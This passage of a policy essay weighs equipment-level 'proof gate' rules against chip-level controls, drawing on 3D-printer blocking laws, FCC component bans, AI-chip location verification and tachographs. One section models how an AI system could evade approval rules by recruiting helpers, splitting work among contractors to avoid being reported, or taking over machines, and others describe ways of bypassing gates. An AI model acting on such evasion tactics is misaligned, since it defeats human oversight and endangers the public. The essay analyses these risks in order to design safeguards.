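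European machinery law is much stricter for builders. The Machinery Regulation defines a manufacturer to include any person or company that makes a machine and puts it into service for its own use. A company that builds a packing robot for its own factory must therefore carry out the same conformity assessment as if it meant to sell the robot, and must use a notified body if the robot's category requires one. The definition also covers private individuals, although, oddly, those who substantially modify a machine are exempt. In practice, authorities are unlikely to hear of a machine in somebody's garage, but labour inspectors do visit factories.

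Vehicle regulators approve self-built machines one at a time. In Britain, somebody who builds a kit car has to present it for an inspection called Individual Vehicle Approval before the licensing agency will register it for the road. The examiner inspects the car itself, so it doesn't need to belong to an approved type. Owners accept this because a car that cannot go on the road is nearly useless.

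American drone rules divide the duties differently, leaving amateurs free to build their own aircraft but regulating one part and the flight. Since September 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration has required makers of most new drones to build in *remote identification*, a radio signal that gives the drone's identity and position. An individual who builds a drone solely for education or recreation is exempt from the production rules. But if the drone has to be registered, generally because it weighs more than 250 grams, the person flying it must attach a separate broadcast module or stay within an area set aside for drones without one. The module must meet a standard the agency accepts. A gate law could likewise let people build their own robots as long as they installed an approved gate module, though a gate is harder to install correctly than a transmitter.

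| Case | Self-built? | US home-built radio rule | EU machinery rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot assembled from a complete kit | Yes | No exemption | Kit's seller is probably the manufacturer |
| Robot assembled from separately approved parts | Yes | Exempt up to five, for personal use | Builder is the manufacturer |
| Modified commercial robot | Usually not | Separate rules on changes | A firm may become the manufacturer; private users are exempt |
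| Company's own production robot | Yes | No exemption for business use | Company is the manufacturer |

### 3D printers that must refuse to print guns

3D printers are the closest current example, because legislators want to put something like a gate into a cheap machine that many people can build at home. New York and California have enacted laws on *blocking technology*, which must prevent a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has examined the design file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or certain parts. As with a proof gate, the machine waits for a check to succeed, but the algorithm only classifies the file, and it can block a harmless design or allow a prohibited one.

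New York acted first. The governor signed the law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). The law prohibits anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer without blocking technology (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). Its definition of a printer includes machines that cut an object out of a block of material under computer control, so it also covers equipment in many ordinary factories (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*).

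The technical standards do not exist yet. A working group has to meet within 90 days of the law taking effect and make recommendations within a further year, and the state then has nine months to write rules. This could take about two years. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write rules until the group changes its mind. The law was expected to take effect later in the summer, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, an article from June.

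California's law, AB 2047, became much weaker on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces summaries of successive versions. At first the state would have certified detection algorithms and verified each model of printer, which is close to type approval. Later versions relied on manufacturers' attestations and a public list of permitted models. Legislators then dropped the list. One version had no sales ban, but the final one restored the ban with conditions.

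The governor signed that version on 26 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), California's Department of Justice must check every quarter, from July 2027 at the latest, whether the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard exists and shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. A standard published in time for the first check could lead to a ban by about July 2030, and one published just before the July 2029 deadline could lead to a ban in 2032. If no standard exists by the deadline, the department may stop checking. The trade publication Fabbaloo, in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* (2026), thought the law would have little force without a standard. The department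 may also let manufacturers certify their own printers.

Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports similar bills in Washington and Colorado, but no third state is known to have enacted a blocking requirement.

Supporters of these laws argue that a ban on making guns does not physically stop anyone from making them. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) notes that printing firearms without a license is already illegal but that nothing really prevents it, and that police report a significant increase. *CRIME WATCH* (2026), by Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the bill, lists recent police seizures. Because these cases were chosen to support the bill, they cannot show how common printed guns are, or how many of the people involved would have built a printer if shops had sold only blocked ones. Supporters did not claim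 that the bill would stop everybody, and the California Assembly's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the May version, says that the bill did not demand a perfect success rate.

The EFF, a digital rights group, argued in April that the technology cannot do what the New York bill requires, because many different shapes can serve as gun parts and a file can be altered until an algorithm no longer detects it. It added that people who intend to print guns illegally can build their own printer from widely available equipment. That is plausible, since hobbyists have built printers ever since the RepRap project, which began in 2005, published designs for a printer that could make many of its own parts. Both state laws regulate sales and other transfers, so somebody who builds a printer and keeps it does not break either sales ban, although using it to make an illegal gun is still a crime.

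Open-source firmware caused a separate dispute. Firmware is the built-in software that drives a printer's motors, and many owners replace it with free versions that anyone can modify. The EFF argued that the original wording of AB 2047 would effectively criminalise the use of any third-party open-source firmware. In June, the bill would still have made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking technology in order to make firearms (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). The legislature tried to accommodate open-source designs, but the EFF still objected in *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026). The signed law does not make it an offence to bypass the technology.

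A proof gate would avoid part of this dispute, because the owner could still change the motion program freely. But the owner could not replace the gate's own software, so somebody who regards full control of a printer as a right would still object, and could build a printer without a gate.

No printer on sale has to meet a blocking standard yet, so these laws are better evidence about legislatures than about evasion. Both legislatures were willing to require a check in a consumer machine, but only once experts or a standards body had found it feasible. A proof-gate law could easily get the same condition, which might delay it for years. 3D printers are also unusually easy for people to build themselves, so their record may make evasion look like a bigger problem than it would be for synthesizers.

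### Who would build a machine to avoid the gate

A careless firm buys what its suppliers offer, and has no reason to design its own robot just to get rid of a gate unless the gate is very slow or expensive. But some firms build their own machines anyway. Amazon, which designs and makes many of its warehouse robots, said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. A law that applied only to sales would miss the machines a firm makes for itself. In the earlier illustration, coverage levelled off at 63 per cent. If a tenth of the machines in that total were in-house ones that the law exempted, coverage would level off at about 57 per cent. A legislature could close most of this gap by copying the European rule on own use, so premise 5 looks reasonably safe for careless firms.

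It is much weaker against a small hostile group. Such a group needs only one machine and may not have to build it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, obtained much of its equipment through front companies. A similar group could look for a synthesizer made before the gate rule or an illegal import. Self-building matters most once those sources have run out, which might take decades.

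How well the group could build its own machine depends on the type of machine. In Ukraine, small workshops have assembled very large numbers of attack drones from parts on general sale, so requiring approval for finished drones would hardly slow down a competent group. A DNA synthesizer is harder to build well because small errors accumulate. If a good machine adds each base successfully 99.5 per cent of the time, it completes a strand of 200 bases in 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent, of attempts. A home-made machine that managed 97 per cent per base would complete about 0.2 per cent. These rates are invented, and a skilled team might do considerably better, but they show how a self-built machine can work and still be too weak to matter.

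Premise 5 is false for a state, because a government can order its own factories to build ungated machines. Only a treaty with inspections could restrain it.

An AI system can't physically build an unapproved machine itself, so it has to recruit people or take over existing machines. It could give its recruits excellent instructions and pay them, which removes two of the usual obstacles to building a machine yourself. But a construction project involves more people and takes longer than sending a program to a robot, and each person might become suspicious. If each helper independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^n for n helpers, or 95 per cent with one helper and about 60 per cent with ten.

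The AI system could reduce the risk of discovery by dividing the work among contractors who each make one harmless-looking component. A human group could do the same, though perhaps less patiently. A firm that assembled the complete machine to order would be selling it and would need approval, so a recruit would have to do the final assembly. Premise 5 therefore holds better against an AI system that cannot persuade anyone than against one that can, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect capable systems to be able to persuade people. The approval requirement would still force the system to involve people, which gives others a chance to notice.

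### Approving the use as well as the sale

One way to address these weaknesses is to require approval before anyone uses a machine, whoever made it. The rules for kit cars and home-built drones already work this way. Such a requirement would cover self-built machines, in-house machines and illegal imports, and with a suitable deadline it could also cover old machines.

Road registration works because driving is public. A car has a number plate, police can stop it, and the owner usually needs insurance. Drones are somewhat similar, since other people can see them and a receiver can detect whether one is broadcasting. A laboratory robot works indoors, where an inspector would need a reason to enter. Governments could make registration a condition of something a laboratory already needs, such as a biosafety permit, insurance or a research grant. Universities and companies would then risk losing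 much more than the robot if they didn't register it. Somebody in a rented garage needs no grant and would not apply for the permit. Approval at the point of use would help a great deal with careless firms, but much less with the small groups for whom premise 5 is already weak.

### Controlling what the machine consumes

Some machines are useless without supplies that are hard to make. A DNA synthesizer uses up special reagents with every base it adds, so suppliers could sell them only to owners of registered, approved machines. The sealed cartridges in Srimokla and Petrie's design are a step in this direction. Restricting the reagents themselves would go further, because it would also affect home-made synthesizers and those sold before the rule, which need reagents too.

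The European Union restricts chemicals that can be used to make explosives in a similar way. Members of the public may not buy some of them above set concentrations, except under licence where a member state allows it, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A reagent rule would affect far fewer people, since hardly anybody makes DNA at home. It would still need exceptions for drug companies that use the same chemistry on a large scale, and an employee at one of these companies could divert some of its stock. Newer synthesizers that use enzymes need different reagents, so an authority would have to keep updating the list.

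Restricting the batteries, motors and sensors used in drones and robot arms would affect millions of harmless buyers, because the same parts go into power tools, bicycles and toys. Nearly all drones and robot arms also contain a controller chip, but a legislature that tried to stop self-built machines by controlling that part would be back to regulating chips.

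## Whether an equipment rule can do without trusted chips

Premise 6 is that an equipment rule costs less, or leaks less, than a rule on chips. An equipment rule still needs some trusted chips, because the gate that blocks bad commands is made of chips. Much of the rule's appeal is that makers could buy ordinary controllers anywhere, since the gate blocks a bad command whatever chip sends it.

Suppose the laboratory robot contains 30 chips. Its main controller, Wi-Fi module and display could all be hostile without making the arm do anything forbidden, because every command has to pass the gate. The processor that runs the proof checker and the memory that holds the specification have to be sound. The chips that report joint positions also matter, because a valid proof based on a false position can still let the arm hit the cabinet wall. The motor drives are harder to classify. A hostile drive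 could turn a joint the wrong way once it has power, but the gate can detect that the joint has left its approved path and cut the supply, although the arm still needs room to brake.

That might leave eight chips to trust instead of 30. A carelessly written program cannot alter those eight, and an AI system that has taken over the robot through its network connection probably can't either, so ordinary chips from a reputable supplier might be good enough. They would not protect against a government that controls a chip factory, or anyone who can change a chip's design before manufacture. American regulators recently had to decide how seriously to take that danger.

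### From finished products to parts

In 2021, the FCC first proposed extending its security bans from products to their parts. Under the old rules, a blacklisted firm could not get its own camera authorized, but another company could build the firm's processor into a camera and sell it. The agency calls this the "component part loophole", and closed it for radio modules in October 2025 and for other digital hardware in July 2026. It now refuses to authorize any device that contains a logic-bearing hardware component from a blacklisted firm, if it would have refused the same device had that firm made it.

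The last condition limits the rule considerably. The Covered List bars all of Huawei's telecommunications equipment, so nobody can get approval for a new mobile-phone base station built around a Huawei processor. The laboratory robot could perhaps still use that processor to run its pump, because Huawei's entry covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, and a pipetting robot is not obviously either. The ban on parts also applies only to firms named on the list. If the FCC bars a company's drones only because the company makes them abroad, other manufacturers can keep buying its chips.

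The ban took effect on 8 September 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. It affects only new authorizations, so shops can keep selling approved products that contain the same chips. The FCC refused a long transition because device makers could have used it to flood the market with suspect products. It did exempt applications already pending, unless the applicant later changes a logic-bearing part.

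The definition covers any physical component that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second, as well as parts that use radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC took nearly all of this from its existing definition of a digital device, and chose 9,000 because it does not regulate interference at lower frequencies. The threshold excludes very little digital hardware. Even the circuit in a quartz watch would probably qualify, because its crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second. In the laboratory robot, the board that drives a motor and the battery's management circuit would count, but not the bare motor, plain battery cells, housing, wires or resistors.

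### What one bad chip can do

The FCC found that a device containing a blacklisted firm's chip poses essentially the same risk as a device made entirely by that firm. A chip maker could hide a function in the chip that copies or reroutes data, or that shuts the device down on command. Antivirus programs are not designed to look for malicious circuits, and a software update usually can't remove them.

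The agency cites an experiment that Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues published in 2016. They added a malicious circuit to an otherwise normal processor. The addition could be as small as a single logic gate, the basic building block of digital chips. When a program repeated an unusual sequence of instructions, the circuit slowly stored charge until it switched and gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to trigger it. In a proof gate, a similar circuit could change the checker's verdict from "rejected" to "accepted".

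This shows that such an attack is possible, but not that any blacklisted firm has carried one out. The real attacks that the FCC mentions tended to come through software. One was AcidRain, malware that erased satellite modems in 2022 without needing a doctored chip.

David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, supported the ban in their comments to the FCC, arguing that such parts can go unnoticed inside larger systems, so people using a device don't know who made its electronics. Chris McGuire, another commenter, thought that a Huawei chip inside another company's product was as dangerous as a Huawei product. He pointed out that each such component runs its own firmware beneath the device's operating system, and that a single person or firm anywhere in the design and manufacturing chain can introduce a flaw. That chain could in principle include an AI system that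 helps design chips, although the FCC dispute was about foreign companies.

CTIA, the American wireless trade association, objected that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague for a company to know which products the rule would bar. It also argued that many of these parts have nothing to do with users' data, and wanted to limit the ban to parts that can read or redirect that data. ITI, which represents technology companies, called the category overbroad and unworkable. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, asked for bright-line rules identifying the components covered. Several companies and associations warned about the cost of tracing parts through long supply chains.

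The FCC replied that an encryption chip that never redirects data might still do harm years later, when a hidden function activated. It thought device makers should pay for checking their suppliers, because their customers have no way to do so. The FCC's definition resolves the complaint about vagueness fairly well, but not the complaint about breadth, because it clearly covers nearly every digital part in a product. That breadth is tolerable in a ban on a limited number of suppliers. If a gate law required somebody to certify every logic-bearing part in a robot, the same definition would turn an equipment rule into a rule on almost all chips.

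The FCC decided not to ban blacklisted firms' software and firmware for now, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. When it adopted the hardware ban, it also proposed a broader rule that would prohibit, or presume against, devices containing any hardware, software or firmware from a blacklisted firm, according to an agency fact sheet. A gate law would have to cover software from the start, because the proof checker is a program, and a clean chip running an altered checker will accept false proofs just as a doctored chip would.

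The episode supports the suspicion that a regime for finished products eventually has to deal with the parts inside them. It is much weaker evidence on whether such a regime could assess a gate, because the new rule concerns who made a part and does not require anyone to examine it. The rule can pass a robot with no gate if its chips come from acceptable suppliers, and it would fail a phone mast with a perfect gate if a blacklisted firm had made the gate's processor.

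### Lists of parts

To enforce a ban on parts, the FCC has to know what each product contains, but its application forms mostly concern radio emissions. The agency therefore proposes that applicants for certification submit a *hardware bill of materials* and a *software bill of materials*, which are complete lists of a product's physical parts and programs. The lists would give each component's producer and place of manufacture, and each country's share of the product's component value. The maker would have to report changes within 30 days.

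The FCC estimates that a hardware list costs up to $10,000 per product, and that a software list costs almost nothing for a new program and less than $5,000 for an existing one. It also estimates that about half of the equipment already meets the proposed requirements. If the other half of the 43,131 certifications issued in 2025 had each required a $10,000 hardware list, the lists would have cost about $216 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since one product can need several certifications. The agency is also considering narrower requirements, such as lists for drones and routers only, or lists that leave out nails and screws.

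A list is only as reliable as the firm that writes it. In July 2026 the FCC accused a drone company, Odyssey Robot, of falsely claiming to make its products in the United States. The agency found the discrepancy only because Odyssey had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which then said it had not assembled any Odyssey devices.

Relabelling makes the problem worse. In February 2024 security researchers reported that strangers could view the video from doorbell cameras sold under the Eken brand, and an FCC commissioner began to investigate. Twelve days later a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC numbers for electrically identical cameras without submitting new tests, using an application that Eken employees had signed. The FCC says it has no quick way to find all the identical products when one is faulty.

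The best reason for a gate law to require lists of parts would be that, if somebody found a flaw in one gate processor, the authority could search the lists for every type of robot that contains it. The lists would not show whether the maker had wired the processor correctly, or whether the robot had a second power supply that bypassed it.

### Chip-level enforcement on AI accelerators

Chip-level enforcement is most developed for AI accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar processors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, so it can read all the data and instructions going in or out. It can also sign statements about what it has read. Guarantee processors in many machines could combine their statements, so that a government could show it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount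 of computation without revealing the exact amount.

If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the signing key. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. The guarantee processor could require new firmware at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if the firmware did not arrive. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together could control the rules. James Petrie and his colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions may have to be less secure and support simpler rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware to existing accelerators, or changing only their firmware or software.

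One of the simpler uses is to check where a chip is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds proves that the chip is no further away than

d = c·t/2,

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply after 1 millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres and cannot be in China. Delays in the network make a chip seem further away than it is, so a smuggler can't use them to make it seem closer. He would have to extract the key or leave a chip with the right key in Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That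 is usually enough to identify the country, though not the building.

The most advanced legislation in this area is the US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. An August 2025 text required a mechanism in each exported chip that "permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025). Another draft in the committee's papers counts periodic auditor visits as a security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). The June 2026 text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip (House Rules Committee, 2026).

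That mechanism might be a human inspector. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that on-site inspection is one of about four options in the March version of the bill, and that the Commerce Department chooses among them. She objects that the inspections would be "periodic" and not necessarily random, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her reading matches the bill's wording.

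The feasibility of the stricter options is also disputed. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said people from Nvidia, an association member, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm it.

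On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would, on its own initiative, require *neoclouds* (firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). According to Converge Digest, the tool uses cryptography to check that a GPU is running approved firmware, and its software agent is open source so that operators can see what data it collects. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties. *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (Mujtaba) reports that Nvidia said the tool had no "kill switch" when it was introduced, which means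 that it can report a missing chip but cannot stop it from working.

By early December the bill had not become law, but its prospects were good. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Even if the bill passes, it will require only that somebody can find out where an accelerator has gone, which is far less ambitious than checking a proof before each computation.

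### Why this does not suit cheap controllers

AI accelerators are good candidates for these controls partly because they are expensive. If a guarantee processor and its enclosure add $300 to an accelerator that costs $30,000, the price rises by 1 per cent. Chip makers sell tens of billions of microcontrollers a year, and many cost less than a dollar each, so adding 50 cents to one of these would raise its price by more than half.

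Most accelerators also run in data centres with permanent network connections and professional staff. A chip there can respond to location checks at any time and install new firmware every three months. The controller in a pump may have no network connection, and the pump's owner may not know that it contains a chip. If such controllers stopped working whenever they missed an update, many pumps would fail needlessly.

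The rules also differ. An accelerator's guarantee processor can check facts about the accelerator, such as its location or how much it has computed, but a controller's gate would need a rule about wells or vials that the chip's designer cannot supply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists as a limitation that its method could govern only the frontier of AI.

A rough calculation shows what a general chip rule might cost. Suppose makers sell 30 billion controllers a year and a gate adds as little as €0.10 to each, for a total of €3 billion a year. If 2 million of the machines sold each year are dangerous enough to need a gate, the rule costs €1,500 for each of them. Nearly all of that money would come from people buying products that don't need a gate, such as toasters and toys.

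### A few trusted chips in many machines

A *mixed design* would apply chip-level scrutiny only to the chips inside the gates. A government would certify a small number of security chips and monitor the factories that make them. Its product approval rules would require every synthesizer, laboratory robot or other dangerous machine to have a gate containing one of these chips. The rest of the machine's electronics could come from anywhere. Srimokla and Petrie's synthesizer resembles this design in putting a guarantee processor inside a product, but nobody appears to have worked out the whole scheme.

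The number of security chips needed looks manageable. If each of the 2 million machines needs one chip measuring 5 millimetres by 5, a standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer might yield about 2,500 of them. The world would need 800 wafers a year, about a day's output for a factory that processes 25,000 a month. Inspectors would have to follow the batch for weeks, because each wafer takes that long to process, but they would not have to watch hundreds of factories all year. Like ordinary controllers, the security chips would probably be mature-node chips, and they are easier to control only because the law would require so few of them.

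The chip designers would publish the circuit plans, and independent laboratories would compare finished chips with them under a microscope. If a laboratory destroyed one chip in every thousand, at €1,000 each, the tests would cost €2 million a year, or €1 per machine. Testing samples is a good way to catch a change that a factory makes to every chip, if the laboratory can recognise the change. It is almost useless against an attacker who swaps a single chip on its way to a particular customer. To make such a swap harder, the factory could give each chip its own secret key and register the matching public key, and the robot's maker could check the chip against the registered key before installing it.

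If there were three chip designs and each evaluation cost €5 million, certification would add perhaps €15 million. Five years of sampling and the €25 million for approving modules and their installation in the earlier example bring the total to €50 million, or €5 for each of 10 million machines. If the gate's parts cost another €30, the buyer of a dangerous machine would pay about €35 extra, while the buyer of a harmless product such as a toaster would pay nothing extra. These figures are all invented, but the chip rule's costs would have to be about 40 times lower to match them.

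A rule that relies on a few chips is very vulnerable to a fault in any one of them. In 2017 researchers discovered that software in widely used security chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, generated keys that an attacker could work out. The chips had passed respected security evaluations, and Estonia had put them in about 750,000 identity cards. The government had to suspend the cards' certificates and issue new ones. If a third of all gates used the same faulty chip, regulators might have to choose between leaving the machines running and stopping a third of the country's laboratories. Using several independent designs reduces this risk but makes evaluation more expensive.

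Governments would also have to agree on whose chips to trust. China might not accept a gate chip from an American factory in its power stations, and the United States would certainly not accept a Chinese one. Petrie and his colleagues want their hardware to be fully open source, with a supply chain that every party can monitor. Under the mixed design, each government could more simply require a chip it trusts in the machines sold on its territory. But makers would then need different gates for different markets and would lose much of the benefit of mutual recognition.

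### Payment cards and tachographs

Payment cards already work in roughly this way. EMVCo, a body owned by the large card networks, runs security evaluations for card chips. Separate standards cover shop terminals, which must erase their secret keys if somebody opens them. More than ten billion chip cards depend on a fairly small number of chip designs, so certified security hardware can be cheap and plentiful.

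The chip has rarely been the weakest part. In 2010 Steven Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge placed a small device between a genuine payment card and a genuine terminal. The device signalled to the terminal that the customer had entered the correct PIN, while the card processed the purchase as one approved by signature. Both chips worked as designed. French criminals later used the same trick with stolen cards and spent about €600,000. A robot's owner could try something similar by putting a device between the gate and the switch that controls the motors, so that the switch receives "accepted" regardless of the gate's actual output. An engineer would therefore still need to inspect the finished robot, even if its chip were certified.

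Payment cards also have an advantage over robots, because a bank's computer checks for a code that only the card's chip can calculate. A card without a working chip is therefore not much use in a modern terminal, but a motor will turn whenever it is supplied with current. A synthesizer could use a similar check to some extent, with sealed reagent cartridges that work only after they receive a signed message from the gate, but a robot arm or a drone has no obvious equivalent.

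Tachographs, the driving-time recorders in lorries, are a closer precedent because the law requires them in a particular kind of machine. Before a European authority can approve a type of digital tachograph, its maker must obtain certificates for its security, its functioning and its compatibility with other approved equipment. A research centre of the European Commission manages the top-level cryptographic keys, and national authorities manage the keys below them. EU law then requires lorry makers to install an approved device. This is almost exactly the mixed design, except that the tachograph records what the driver does but does not stop the lorry. As one would expect, some drivers got around the secure electronics by holding a magnet near the sensor that measured the lorry's movement.

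### The three rules compared

The table uses the running example, in which machines last 15 years. The coverage figures leave out tampering, and the money figures are the invented ones above.

| | Chip rule | Equipment rule | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage after 5 and 15 years | 24% and 84%, if authorities can police the supply of chips | 21% and 63% | 21% and 63%, if it starts at the same time |
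| Verification burden | Dozens of chip designers and hundreds of factories | About €25 million for 1,000 types, using approved modules | About €50 million over five years, including a few chip designs and factories |
| Time to effect | After makers redesign their chips and use up old stock | From the first newly approved machines | Later, if the law waits for certified chips |
| Evasion | Old stock, smuggled chips, unmonitored factories | Old, self-built and altered machines; doctored gate chips | Old, self-built and altered machines; doctoring a gate chip is much harder |
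| Cost to harmless products | High, because every appliance needs the new chips | Low, if the law defines its categories well | Low, for the same reason |

The mixed design could lose much of its early benefit if the rule had to wait for certified chips. With a two-year delay, coverage five years after the law passed would be about 13 per cent instead of 21. A legislature could avoid this by requiring gates with ordinary chips first and certified chips from a later date. Owners would eventually replace the early gates, which would still stop careless programs and most remote attacks in the meantime.

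Premise 6 looks strong on cost. On leakage, the only figure that clearly favours the chip rule is its 84 per cent coverage after 15 years, which assumes that every new machine contains a chip from a supplier the authorities can police. If more than a quarter of new machines used chips from other suppliers, the chip rule's coverage would fall below the equipment rule's 63 per cent.
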